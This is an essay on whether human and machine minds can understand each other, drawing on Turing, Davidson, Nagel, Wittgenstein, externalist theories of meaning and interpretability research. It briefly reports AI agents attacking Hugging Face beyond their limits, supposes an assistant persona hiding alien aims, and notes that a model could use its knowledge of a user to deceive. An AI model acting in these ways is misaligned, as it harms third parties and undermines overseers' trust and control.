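# Whether human and machine minds can understand each other

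## What it means for one mind to understand another

The question of whether people and machines can understand each other has two parts. The first is whether people can work out what an artificial system is doing and why. The second is whether artificial systems, which now teach, advise and console people, can understand those people without sharing their lives. Both belong partly to the philosophy of mind and language, but now that there are capable machines to test, they can also be studied through experiments.

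In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed to judge machines by a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then answered objections, including claims that no machine would ever be kind or friendly, enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love, make a mistake, know right from wrong, show a sense of humour, use words properly or do anything really new. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for any purpose slightly different from the one they were designed for.

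Turing admitted that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream might seem frivolous. A machine might conceivably be made to enjoy the dish, he wrote, but any attempt to do so would be idiotic. He included this inability because it contributes to others, such as the difficulty of "the same kind of friendliness" arising between a man and a machine as between two white men, or two black men. The comparison has aged badly. Turing seems to have thought that friendliness grows partly out of shared tastes and pleasures, and that a being that can't taste has fewer of them to share.

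Turing also thought that many items on the list were disguised doubts about consciousness, like the one the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised when he demanded a sonnet written from felt emotion. On the strictest version of that doubt, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and in practice people settle for the polite convention that everyone does. Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking his question. The same goes for questions about understanding. The word "mind" can mean whatever in a person or a machine takes in information and produces intelligent behaviour, which leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

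### Four kinds of understanding

Someone who says she does not understand her brother may mean that she cannot predict what he will do, or that she can predict it but cannot make sense of it. *Predictive understanding* is being able to say what another mind will do. *Interpretive understanding* is making sense of that mind by attributing beliefs, aims, reasons and meanings to it. *Mechanistic understanding* is knowing which internal processes produce its behaviour. *Empathic understanding* is grasping its state by feeling or imagining it from the inside. A mind's *intelligibility* is the degree to which another mind can understand it, which may be high in one of these senses and low in another.

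A man who has played chess with the same woman every Thursday for years knows that she will exchange queens as soon as she is a pawn ahead. He has never worked out why, so he can predict the move but not interpret it. When he plays a stranger at a tournament, he may see the sense of a sacrifice once it is made, even though he would never have predicted it. When his Thursday partner leaves a rook undefended and turns red, he knows how that feels because he has often done it himself, even if he cannot tell what she overlooked. Neither he nor anyone else at the club knows anything about the events in her brain that led to the blunder.

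People often know how a machine works and still fail to predict what it will do. Turing reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not calculated far enough or had calculated carelessly. He thought people expect otherwise because they wrongly assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Inferring a mechanism from behaviour can be just as hard. Turing had set up a programme on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones.

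### What understanding consists in

These four kinds of understanding differ in what someone grasps about another mind. A further question is what has to be true of the one who grasps it, which becomes pressing when that one is a machine. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by authors from philosophy, psychology and computer science, treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target. The question "Do language models understand language?" is then incomplete, because it doesn't specify which system or which target. The system might be a whole class of models, one particular trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who prompts it. The target might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

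Once system and target are fixed, people can still disagree about the relation. Chen and colleagues bring this out with two imaginary programs that state how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of actual observations: so far after one second, so far after two. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where *t* is the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table on the cases that the table contains. On a certain test LOOK-UP returns the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. (The figures are invented, like the programs.) A "Dr Benchmark", who takes test performance to be at least part of what understanding is, concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. "Dr Decode" treats the score as indirect evidence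 and gives the prize to EQUATION, because its inner structure captures how distance depends on time.

Dr Decode holds a *model-based* account, on which understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what the system can do. Ability-based accounts need not favour LOOK-UP. A table with entries only for whole seconds has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION's formula gives about 31 metres. If the ability that counts is handling new cases, EQUATION does better on this account too, and the 83% figure measures the wrong thing.

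Each account has a weakness. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person constantly misapplies it, and few would say that such a person understands the law. The right internal structure seems to count for little if the person can't use it. Abilities, on the other hand, have to be inferred from a finite number of performances. AI models that lead on a well-known test can stumble when researchers change the test slightly, and even a flawless record in a vacuum would not settle whether EQUATION understands falling objects in general or only objects that fall without air resistance. This is one reason researchers who care mainly about performance end up examining a system's internal structure.

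Chen and colleagues add two optional requirements that can be attached to either account. The first is history. A model trained to sort photographs may label a picture "class 949". On the historical view, this is a label for strawberries because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. In another example, an AI therapist has come to know a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands only the first Alex is counting history as part of understanding.

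The other requirement is experience. Understanding someone's grief plausibly requires knowing what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person who has tasted strawberries might understand them more deeply than one who has only heard them described. They also see a way to weaken the requirement. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate inner model of love without having loved, but the understanding lies in the model, and the experience is only how the person acquired it. If so, the question about machines is whether they can acquire such a model in some other way.

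The same performance can count as understanding in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a widower will want company on Sundays and silence on weekdays. On an ability-based account, it has predictive understanding of him. Whether it also has empathic understanding depends on whether that requires experience, which more tests of the same kind could not settle.

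### Language models, representations and chains of thought

Most of the machines now at issue are *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how it takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. That software may also let the model search the web or run programs, and users talk to the model and the software together.

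Developers train the network by showing it text, comparing its guess with the token that actually came next, and adjusting the weights to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to compute its probabilities. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the result in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing programs, in a stage called *post-training*. One common method rewards the replies that human judges prefer.

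While a network processes a text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A *representation* is a pattern in these activations that tracks some feature of the input and helps produce the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three tests for whether a pattern represents a feature, such as a text being in French. First, an observer with access to the activations must be able to tell from the pattern whether the text is French. Second, removing that information must make the model worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong, so copying it from a French text into the processing of an English one must make the model more likely to treat the English as French.

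A *chain of thought* is the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards its answer. For an arithmetic problem, the model may write out intermediate sums, try a second method and correct a mistake before it replies. Pachocki attributes much of the capability of current models to this verbalised process. People can read the text because it is largely in ordinary language, but they may not learn from it what the network computed.

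### Five claims in the word "alien"

People who doubt that anyone could understand AI systems often call them alien. Pachocki does so in the title of his essay, where the word covers three claims. He says that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence, that no description people can fully grasp captures how it works overall, and that nobody should assume it follows human principles by default. Each claim could be true without the others. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the uses of the word more finely, and its distinctions yield five claims in all.

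Calling a machine alien may mean only that its mix of abilities differs from a person's. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, reports that general-purpose models excel in complex settings but fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. No person has quite that mix. It makes the models harder to predict from one task to the next, but an unusual mix of abilities does not prevent interpretation, since we can understand a brilliant mathematician who has a poor sense of direction.

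Someone else may mean that the machine has different goals. Pachocki's example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed one rule they had learned, against manipulating people, but broke other limits that the same values should have led them to respect. Pierucci and colleagues draw a more speculative version from work by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in which the friendly assistant is a role played by an underlying agent whose aims might be nothing like a person's. But even unwelcome aims may be fully describable, just as people have understood their enemies' goals well enough to fear them.

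A third use concerns ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a search for research proposals that make sense but working scientists are unlikely to think of. One model estimates whether a combination of ideas would form a viable line of research, and another estimates whether existing research communities are placed to produce it. The method looks for combinations that score high on the first and low on the second. Once somebody writes these proposals down, they are no longer alien, and scientists can read, test and reject them like any others.

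A process has *opacity* for an observer who does not know or cannot survey its relevant steps. Neural networks are opaque in an unusual way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers have every weight, can repeat any run exactly and can intervene at any point, yet still lack a higher-level account of how the network does what it does. Opacity is a direct obstacle to mechanistic understanding, but it depends on what the observer knows, so it can diminish as methods improve. It also does not imply that the process itself is peculiar, since people have been opaque to one another in this sense throughout history and have still been able to converse.

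The strongest claim is that machines have *alien concepts*, which are distinctions that a machine represents and uses but that people cannot express or learn. Pierucci and colleagues argue that investigators might find where such a distinction sits in a network, measure when it is active and see what changes when they alter it, without being able to say what it distinguishes. The investigators would keep much of their predictive and mechanistic understanding, but interpretation would suffer, because it works by ascribing thoughts that the interpreter can also think. Pierucci and colleagues present alien concepts as a possibility and treat whether actual models have them as an empirical question.

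A system could outperform every living mathematician, pursue a goal its makers never intended, propose an experiment nobody had thought of, and resist every attempt to trace its computations, all without having any alien concepts. Arguments in this area easily move from one of these claims to another, usually to the claim that the system has alien concepts.

### Understanding in two directions

The inquiry so far has mostly concerned how people understand machines. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that this depends on how well machines understand people, and vice versa. They propose that a language model should help people to understand it much as a good teacher helps a pupil. Over a long conversation, the model would work out what the user knows and where she is confused (that she has never heard of gravitational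 waves, for instance), so that it didn't have to guess what needed explaining. It would then fit its explanations to her, which would help her to understand the model better.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal depends on the model's cooperation. They recommend inspecting the network directly when the stakes are high and the model might deceive. Understanding a person does not by itself make a machine easier for that person to understand, because knowing what someone believes is as useful for misleading them as for teaching them.

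Humans and machines have different advantages in understanding each other. Researchers can change one number inside a network and run the same conversation again, which no machine can do to the person it is talking with. But a language model is trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people have no comparable record of how machines think.

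## Whether a mind could be beyond all human interpretation

A mind whose thoughts nobody else could share would be impossible to interpret. Well before machines could talk, philosophers asked whether such a mind could exist. Their discussion grew out of a problem about translation.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a guess. She can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and seeing whether people assent. Her only evidence is what is happening around the speakers and which sentences they accept. Quine called her task *radical translation*, and he thought the evidence would never completely settle the translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts and a brief stage of its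 life, so "Gavagai" might mean any of these.

Quine also held that if the linguist's translations make the speakers seem to believe absurdities, she should doubt the translations before she doubts the speakers. This is the *principle of charity*, which requires an interpreter to assume that a speaker is mostly right and mostly rational.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, turned this rule of method into an argument against wholly alien minds. He rejected the idea that peoples, periods or creatures might have "conceptual schemes" so different that the thoughts of one have no counterpart in another. He noticed that defenders of this idea tend to undermine it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi could not be calibrated with English, but then explained in English what Hopi sentences mean.

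Davidson begins by tying conceptual schemes to languages. Speakers of different languages share a scheme if someone can translate one language into the other, so a wholly alien scheme would belong to a language with no significant part that could be translated into ours. Davidson believes that whatever nobody can interpret isn't language, but he thinks this needs an argument. He first points out how closely speech and thought depend on each other. A man who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally present himself as believing it. We have little ground for crediting anyone with such specific beliefs and intentions unless we can translate his words. If we can't translate any of them, we also seem to lose the evidence that we are dealing with a thinker.

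Someone who believes in untranslatable conceptual schemes therefore needs another way to tell that sounds are a language. One possible criterion is that a language organises the world, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson replies that organising a closet means arranging the things in it. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out objects, such as shoes and shirts, and then we share enough with its speakers to begin translating.

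Perhaps, instead, a language is whatever fits the evidence of the senses. But sentences that fit all the evidence there could ever be are simply true sentences. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson doubts that we understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence of that language, a statement of this form:

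"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side names the foreign sentence and the right side translates it. If nobody could translate a language, we would have nothing to write on the right side.

Davidson uses charity to explain how interpretation gets started. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands.) She may have mistaken the boat, or she may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can't tell what she believes without knowing what her words mean, or what they mean without knowing what she believes. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably reinterpret the word. With a complete stranger, you have this problem with every word. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson writes, because the only way to begin is to assume that the sentences the stranger accepts are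 mostly true, and to match them with circumstances that would make them true. You can identify disagreements only once most of the matching has succeeded.

If this is right, anyone we can recognise as a thinker agrees with us about most things, so we could never be in a position to judge that a speaker's concepts differ radically from ours.

That conclusion is weaker than the claim that no mind is wholly alien, because it concerns only what we could judge. The stronger claim also requires that a thinker we could never recognise would not be a thinker. The appeal to Tarski does not establish this, because his requirement applies to theories of truth that we write in our own language, which have to translate the language they describe. A speaker of an untranslatable language could write her own theory of truth in that language.

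Davidson would ask what makes her marks a theory of truth if nobody here can read them. He raises the same objection to the suggestion that we might translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian may tell us so, but then we have to wonder whether we have understood him.

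The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a case that tests this argument. In his novel *Solaris* (1961), an ocean covers a planet that circles two suns. The planet's orbit should be unstable, but the ocean appears to keep it steady. Scientists have filled libraries with descriptions of the vast shapes that rise from the ocean's surface, but they have not found out what any of the shapes are for. After researchers at a station above the ocean bombard it with X-rays, each of them receives a visitor drawn from his own memory. The psychologist Kris Kelvin's visitor takes the form of his dead wife, and nobody can tell whether the ocean produced her as a gift, as an experiment or by reflex.

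Davidson would ask these scientists why they think the ocean has a mind at all. Their best evidence is the orbit, and it counts as evidence because they can understand wanting a steady one. To that extent they have interpreted the ocean, so Davidson's point still holds. But the ocean utters no sentences to which they could apply the principle of charity, and understanding one aim doesn't help them understand the rest of its mind. A mind could be recognisable from a single aim and otherwise remain obscure, which is nearly as bad for an interpreter as complete failure.

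### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by considering minds superior to ours, rather than merely foreign ones. He imagined people with "a permanent mental age of nine" (quoted in Haddock, *McDowell and Idealism*). These people could never grasp some truths that the rest of us know, however patiently we taught them, and they would be wrong to conclude that reality stops where their understanding does. If higher beings stood to us as we stand to these people, they could say that some truths are beyond us too, and we would have no better reason than these people have to think that false.

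Claiming that there are things we cannot conceive seems paradoxical, since the claim itself seems to conceive of them. Haddock removes the apparent paradox by distinguishing between referring to a fact and thinking that it is so. We can refer to certain facts as "facts we cannot think" without being able to think any of them, just as someone can mention the theorem on the last page of a textbook without knowing what the theorem is.

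Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, complains that Nagel only explains why it is natural to disagree with Davidson. Davidson's reason for departing from the natural view was his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people believe in free will.

He then offers a better case. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that he never will, except in simple positions. Yet he has every concept in the explanation, including king and move. Being able to express a truth in one's own language is therefore different from being able to understand it. Davidson can hold that we could translate whatever higher beings say, and still allow that we couldn't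 understand some of the translations.

This saves Davidson's argument, but people who want to understand an advanced machine hope for more than a correct translation that nobody can follow. The child's failure is limited, though. He knows that both players want to win, that one has given up and that the reason has to do with checkmate. Nagel's nine-year-olds, too, could talk with their elders about the weather and lunch. Davidson doesn't object to such cases. He says that we can be clear about local breakdowns in translation because the successful translation around them shows us where they are. Nagel's example counts against the view that we can understand everything in every mind, but it doesn't describe a mind that we can't understand at all.

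Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is about a superior mind of this kind. A supercomputer built for the American military loses interest in strategy and lectures to people instead. It speaks their language fluently, simplifies its ideas for them, and tells them that there are levels of reason they cannot reach. A second machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people, and Golem tells them about her. The audience is roughly where Davidson put us with the Saturnian, relying on Golem's word about a speaker they can't question. But they could also look for evidence beyond testimony. The child at the chessboard can see who keeps winning, and Golem's listeners could check its predictions, or any proofs it gave in terms they could follow. They might then have good evidence that Golem understood more than they did, without learning what it understood.

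### Closed minds and extended minds

The British philosopher Colin McGinn defined the possibility that Nagel raised. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though that property is real. McGinn also describes a mind whose every idea copies something it has perceived. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain anything that we explain using atoms. But it might notice that something needed explaining, and it would then be puzzled forever. McGinn believes that people are in this position over how the brain produces consciousness, much like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity.

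His reasons for that belief concern consciousness in particular, for instance that introspection doesn't reveal how experiences depend on the brain. They don't extend to the question of what a neural network is computing. But the general point still holds that human minds are biological products with a particular makeup, and nothing guarantees that this makeup lets them understand every true theory, including the true theory of some other mind.

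In a review titled *The Brain and its Boundaries*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) calls McGinn's position embarrassing. He grants that some phenomena might defy human understanding for ever, but thinks we learn little from the limits of the unaided brain, because people think with aids. Nobody could grasp long division, let alone calculus, without pencil and paper or the like. Language is the greatest of these aids. McGinn drew on Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, who had both praised the brain's capacity to parse an endless number of sentences. If we can understand all of them, Dennett asks, why not the ones that state the solution? The monkey, he argues, isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't even understand the question. He challenges McGinn to produce a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer.

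Edward's imaginary chess-playing child seems to be an example of someone who can understand a question but not its answer. He sees why somebody might ask about the resignation, but the answer is beyond him. Dennett would presumably give him pencil and paper, and with enough of it the child could go through every reply to every move and find that each line ends in checkmate. He would then know that the answer was right. It is less clear that he would understand it, because he would still lack the grasp of the whole that lets a strong player see it. It is also not obvious that Dennett's challenge is fair. A creature that can't frame a question won't be puzzled by it, yet it is more thoroughly closed to the answer than a creature that is puzzled. People could be in that position about some feature of a machine's thinking without knowing it.

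Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People may be unable to represent a theory at all, or they may be able to state and use it without it ever making intuitive sense to them. Quantum physics is a fair example of the second. Dennett quotes Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands it, although physicists calculate with it every day. A theory of a machine mind might also never make intuitive sense, but people could still discover and apply it.

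The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Dennett. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he maintains that people could come to explain anything that can be explained. He argues partly from the theory of computation. A universal computer can perform any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and a person with enough paper can do the work of a universal computer. On this view, another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both by building machines.

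Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk with a calculator and enough time could do every multiplication a language model uses to produce a reply in Finnish, and still know no Finnish. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which the clerk could also carry out. But then the understanding would seem to belong to the whole system of clerk, rules and paper, and the clerk might still not understand. A computation may also be too long for a person to grasp as a whole. Tools and notation have greatly extended the limits of human thought, and nobody has shown where this must stop. But they may not always extend those limits fast enough, and the person using the tools may not understand what they produce.

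### The lion and the argument from difference

Unlike these thinkers, Ludwig Wittgenstein put much weight on how a creature lives. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he described travellers who arrive in a country with entirely strange traditions and cannot understand the people, even if they have mastered the language.

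Earlier in the same book he holds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. If people agreed on the definition of a metre but got wildly different results whenever they measured the same table, they would have no practice of measuring, and the word "metre" would be useless to them. Such agreement depends on shared reactions. When someone points, other people look in the direction of the finger. Wittgenstein imagines a person who naturally looks from the fingertip towards the wrist. Nobody could teach him anything by pointing until they had changed that reaction. Wittgenstein calls the shared activities and reactions within which words have their meaning a *form of life*.

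Davidson also makes understanding depend on agreement, but his interpreter can find much of it by choosing suitable translations, whereas the agreement Wittgenstein requires must already exist in what people do. Even so, the lion is an odd example, because we know what it is to be hungry, to guard our young and to rest in the shade, and anyone who sees a lion crouch near a zebra has a fair idea of what it is doing. It is also odd that people who believe in closed minds find support in Wittgenstein. *La question de la réalité du point de vue externe* (Waymel, 2018) explains that Nagel regarded him as the twentieth century's most influential defender of the view that reality cannot extend beyond what we could think.

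Applied to machines, the lion suggests an *argument from difference*:

1. Two minds can share understanding only if they share reactions.
2. Machines lack human reactions.
3. So people and machines cannot share understanding.

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, make a similar argument about extraterrestrials. They argue that human intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of claws or armour. A species with other adaptations might solve the same problems differently, and might see no more intelligence in us than we see in fish. It might not even recognise our equations or art as the products of minds. Drawing on feminist philosophy, they add that social position shapes how one comes to know the world, so a different society would widen the gap. They conclude that it is very likely that such creatures would be completely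 different from us and that communication would be impossible.

Their reasons support the possibility of a mind beyond all human interpretation much better than they support its likelihood. They concede that there are strong arguments that physics and biology limit the forms intelligence can take. Differences in social position don't rule out communication, since a duchess can talk to her gardener. Comparison with human beings is a good test for each premise, because people differ from one another in their reactions as well as their circumstances.

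A juror who has been blind from birth hears a witness say that a car was red. She knows that this contradicts another witness, who said it was blue, and that street lighting can mislead people about colours. She can weigh the testimony as well as the other jurors can, though she has never reacted to red. McGinn holds that she cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. Dennett objects that McGinn assumes this without argument. Even if McGinn is right, she lacks one concept and still understands nearly everything people say using the word "red". Similarly, a man who has never wanted children may miss something in what his sister feels when she is desperate for them, but he understands what she wants and why she avoids christenings.

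People can share a great deal of understanding without sharing the feelings involved, but not without agreeing in their judgements. Two people who never agreed about whether it was raining, or whether two things were the same colour, could not begin to understand each other. The premise about shared reactions is plausible if "reactions" means the judgements people make and how they extend examples to new cases, but for most purposes it is false if "reactions" means what they feel.

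The premise about machines fits the opposite reading. A language model presumably doesn't get thirsty or blush. But after training on human writing, it will usually agree that a red car isn't blue, and it will continue 2, 4, 6 with 8. Only experiments can show how far the agreement extends and whether it breaks down where human agreement wouldn't.

The argument from difference works only if "reactions" means the same thing in both premises, and neither reading of the word makes both premises secure. A weaker conclusion is still reasonable, that we should expect gaps in understanding between minds that react differently, and that these gaps will be widest when the subject is the reaction itself.

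### What the bat shows

Nagel's best-known example of such a gap is the bat, which he takes to be conscious and which finds its way by listening to the echoes of its own cries. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he says he can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. But he learns from this only what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, and he wants to know what it is like for the bat.

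More science of the usual sort may not help. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes objective understanding as coming from stepping back from one's own point of view and forming a conception that depends on it less. This works well for lightning, which exists however anyone experiences it, but when one is trying to understand a point of view, stepping back leads further away from it.

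In Nagel's bat example, a zoologist lacks only empathic understanding, and only in part, because Nagel allows that bats feel versions of pain, fear and hunger. She can still predict that the bat will turn towards a moth, interpret it as wanting the moth and taking it to be on the left, and investigate the mechanism. A review of Nagel's later book in The New York Review of Books notes that we could know all about the brain mechanisms of bat sonar without having the slightest idea what the experience is like. The example also assumes that there is something it is like to be a bat. If there is nothing it is like to be a given machine, it has no inner experience for people to fail to understand.

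### Meaning from outside

The argument from difference assumes that one mind can grasp what another means only if the two are alike inwardly. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject this assumption for AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores people's credit. A bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because SmartCredit has given her a score of 550 out of 1,000. When she asks what the number means, the bank says it represents how creditworthy she is, and she then asks what *makes* it mean that.

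The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. Nothing in it is recognisably about credit. The bank also shows her the calculation for her own case, in which the network takes about 100,000 numbers describing her finances and social media, performs millions of operations on them, and outputs 550. She points to one neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means, and the bank tells her that it means nothing by itself.

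The training history is more promising. Programmers gave the network millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor, and the network adjusted its weights until its outputs came close to those scores. With different training data, the same starting network could have become a program for judging people's politics. Cappelen and Dever build on such facts to defend a form of *externalism*, the view that what a word or state is about depends partly on its connections with things outside the speaker or system.

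Externalists first argued about people that what a thought is about can depend on its causal history. A woman who has overheard the name "Gödel" on a train can wonder who Gödel was. Her question is about Gödel, even though nothing in her head singles him out, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man himself. Cappelen and Dever think existing theories are too closely tailored to human beings, so they remove the human details and keep the general pattern. On their view, the outputs of SmartCredit, a credit-scoring system, are about credit risk because of their causal history, whatever goes on between its layers.

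If this is right, a machine could be however different from us inside and still produce states whose contents we can put into words. The view also gives charity a new form. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing among theories of content by how much knowledge they give the interpreter, rather than aiming for agreement or similarity. Interpretation could still fail in some cases, because a state might be connected with a feature of the world for which people have no concept.

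A serious objection is that history may not settle what a state is about, and that even when it does, it may leave out what we wanted to know. Towards the end of their book, Cappelen and Dever discuss what makes a network a stop-sign detector, as well as adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a network misclassify it. Suppose such a change makes the network call a stop sign something else. An externalist can say that the network has made a mistake about stop signs, since it learned from stop signs. But the same history also fits a critic's claim that the network never detected stop signs, only some pattern that the stop signs in its training pictures happened to share.

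Externalists can reply that a prospector who mistakes pyrite for gold still means gold, not any shiny yellow stone. But the prospector will accept a chemist's correction, while a network with fixed weights that nobody retrains has no comparable way of deferring to experts. One could say instead that the purposes of the people who built and use the network make its output about stop signs, but then the meaning depends more on them than on the machine.

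Even if the externalist is right and Lucie's score of 550 is about her creditworthiness, she still doesn't know which considerations led to it. It could have been her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. She can use the output's training history to interpret the verdict, but she could learn the reasons for it only if the system's states between input and output also had contents and someone could find out what they were.

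## Whether a different origin makes a different kind of mind

Cappelen and Dever treat a network's history as helpful for interpreting it. On their view, SmartCredit's scores are about credit because of its training. But a network's history can also give us reason to expect difficulty in understanding it. Evolution shaped human minds over millions of years, in bodies that needed food and allies, and each of us then grew up among other people. A language model gets its weights from training, mostly on predicting text. According to the *argument from origin*, if the process that makes a mind determines how it thinks, such different processes should make very different kinds of mind.

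Pachocki warns against assuming that machines follow human principles, or extend them to new cases as people would, because machines come from a "fundamentally different process". For example, developers might train a system never to lie to customers. A person who had learned this rule would probably see that it also forbids misleading a customer with carefully chosen truths. The system might not, and Pachocki says there is no satisfactory theory of how networks generalise that would let us predict whether it will. His warning is only about what people can assume, so it would hold even if machines turned out to think much as we do. Showing that their minds are alien would require knowing what kinds of minds the process produces.

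Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, bases a similar argument on what a mind can do rather than how it arose. An artificial agent with general intelligence would have different internal states from ours and could act in different ways. Minai infers that people and such agents would typically lack a common framework of representation in which to agree on values, just as people and other animals lack one. Still, a shepherd and her dog understand each other well enough to herd sheep together, even though they can't discuss fairness.

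### Maps of possible minds

People who make this argument often describe a vast space of possible minds in which humans occupy a tiny region. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman introduced the idea in a 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. He wanted people to stop looking for one major boundary between things with minds and things without. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman proposed describing what different minds can do, such as recognise a face or appreciate a poem, and then explaining what enables them to do it. He expected to find many discontinuities and many extremes, not a single continuum from thermostats to people.

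Sloman's work gives little support to the idea that a different origin makes a different kind of mind. He remarked that identical computers from one production line can behave very differently when they run different programs, so we may learn little about a machine's mind from knowing how it was made. In *Can we design a mind* (2002), he also rejected the view that the minds evolution has produced are unintelligible tangles that merely happen to work. He held that the space of possible designs has an intelligible structure, which would give people a way to study even an unfamiliar mind.

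*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, maps the possible kinds of mind. All humans fit into a small dot on this map, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much. Around the dot is a region of minds that may be much smarter than ours but are still people in some sense. The next region contains whatever those minds might grow into, and beyond it is every other possible mind. Yudkowsky argues that "artificial intelligence" covers so much of this space that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a human resembles a petunia.

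Yudkowsky illustrates how many minds are possible by considering only those that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do something or that none do, and recommends looking at how a particular mind is made. His advice applies equally to anyone who concludes from the map of possible minds that the machines people are building will be alien.

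The number of possible minds is also a poor guide to their variety. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, shows that there are infinitely many by taking a mind with a favourite number, copying it, adding one to the copy's favourite number, and repeating this forever. The proof works if a single fact can distinguish two minds, but a mind that prefers 8 is barely different from an otherwise identical mind that prefers 7. Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has finitely many states, so no human could fully understand a mind with far more. That is true if full understanding requires a separate mental state for every state of the other mind. By that standard, nobody fully understands a friend either, because tracking all of the friend's states would take up one's whole mind.

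### Which minds training reaches

Almost no possible string of a million letters is readable, but nobody infers that the next novel will be gibberish, because novelists don't pick strings at random. Developers don't pick minds at random either. They choose a design, and training then adjusts the weights to improve performance on some task. We can't infer what the minds they build will be like from the number of alien minds in the space of possible minds unless we know which parts of that space this method reaches.

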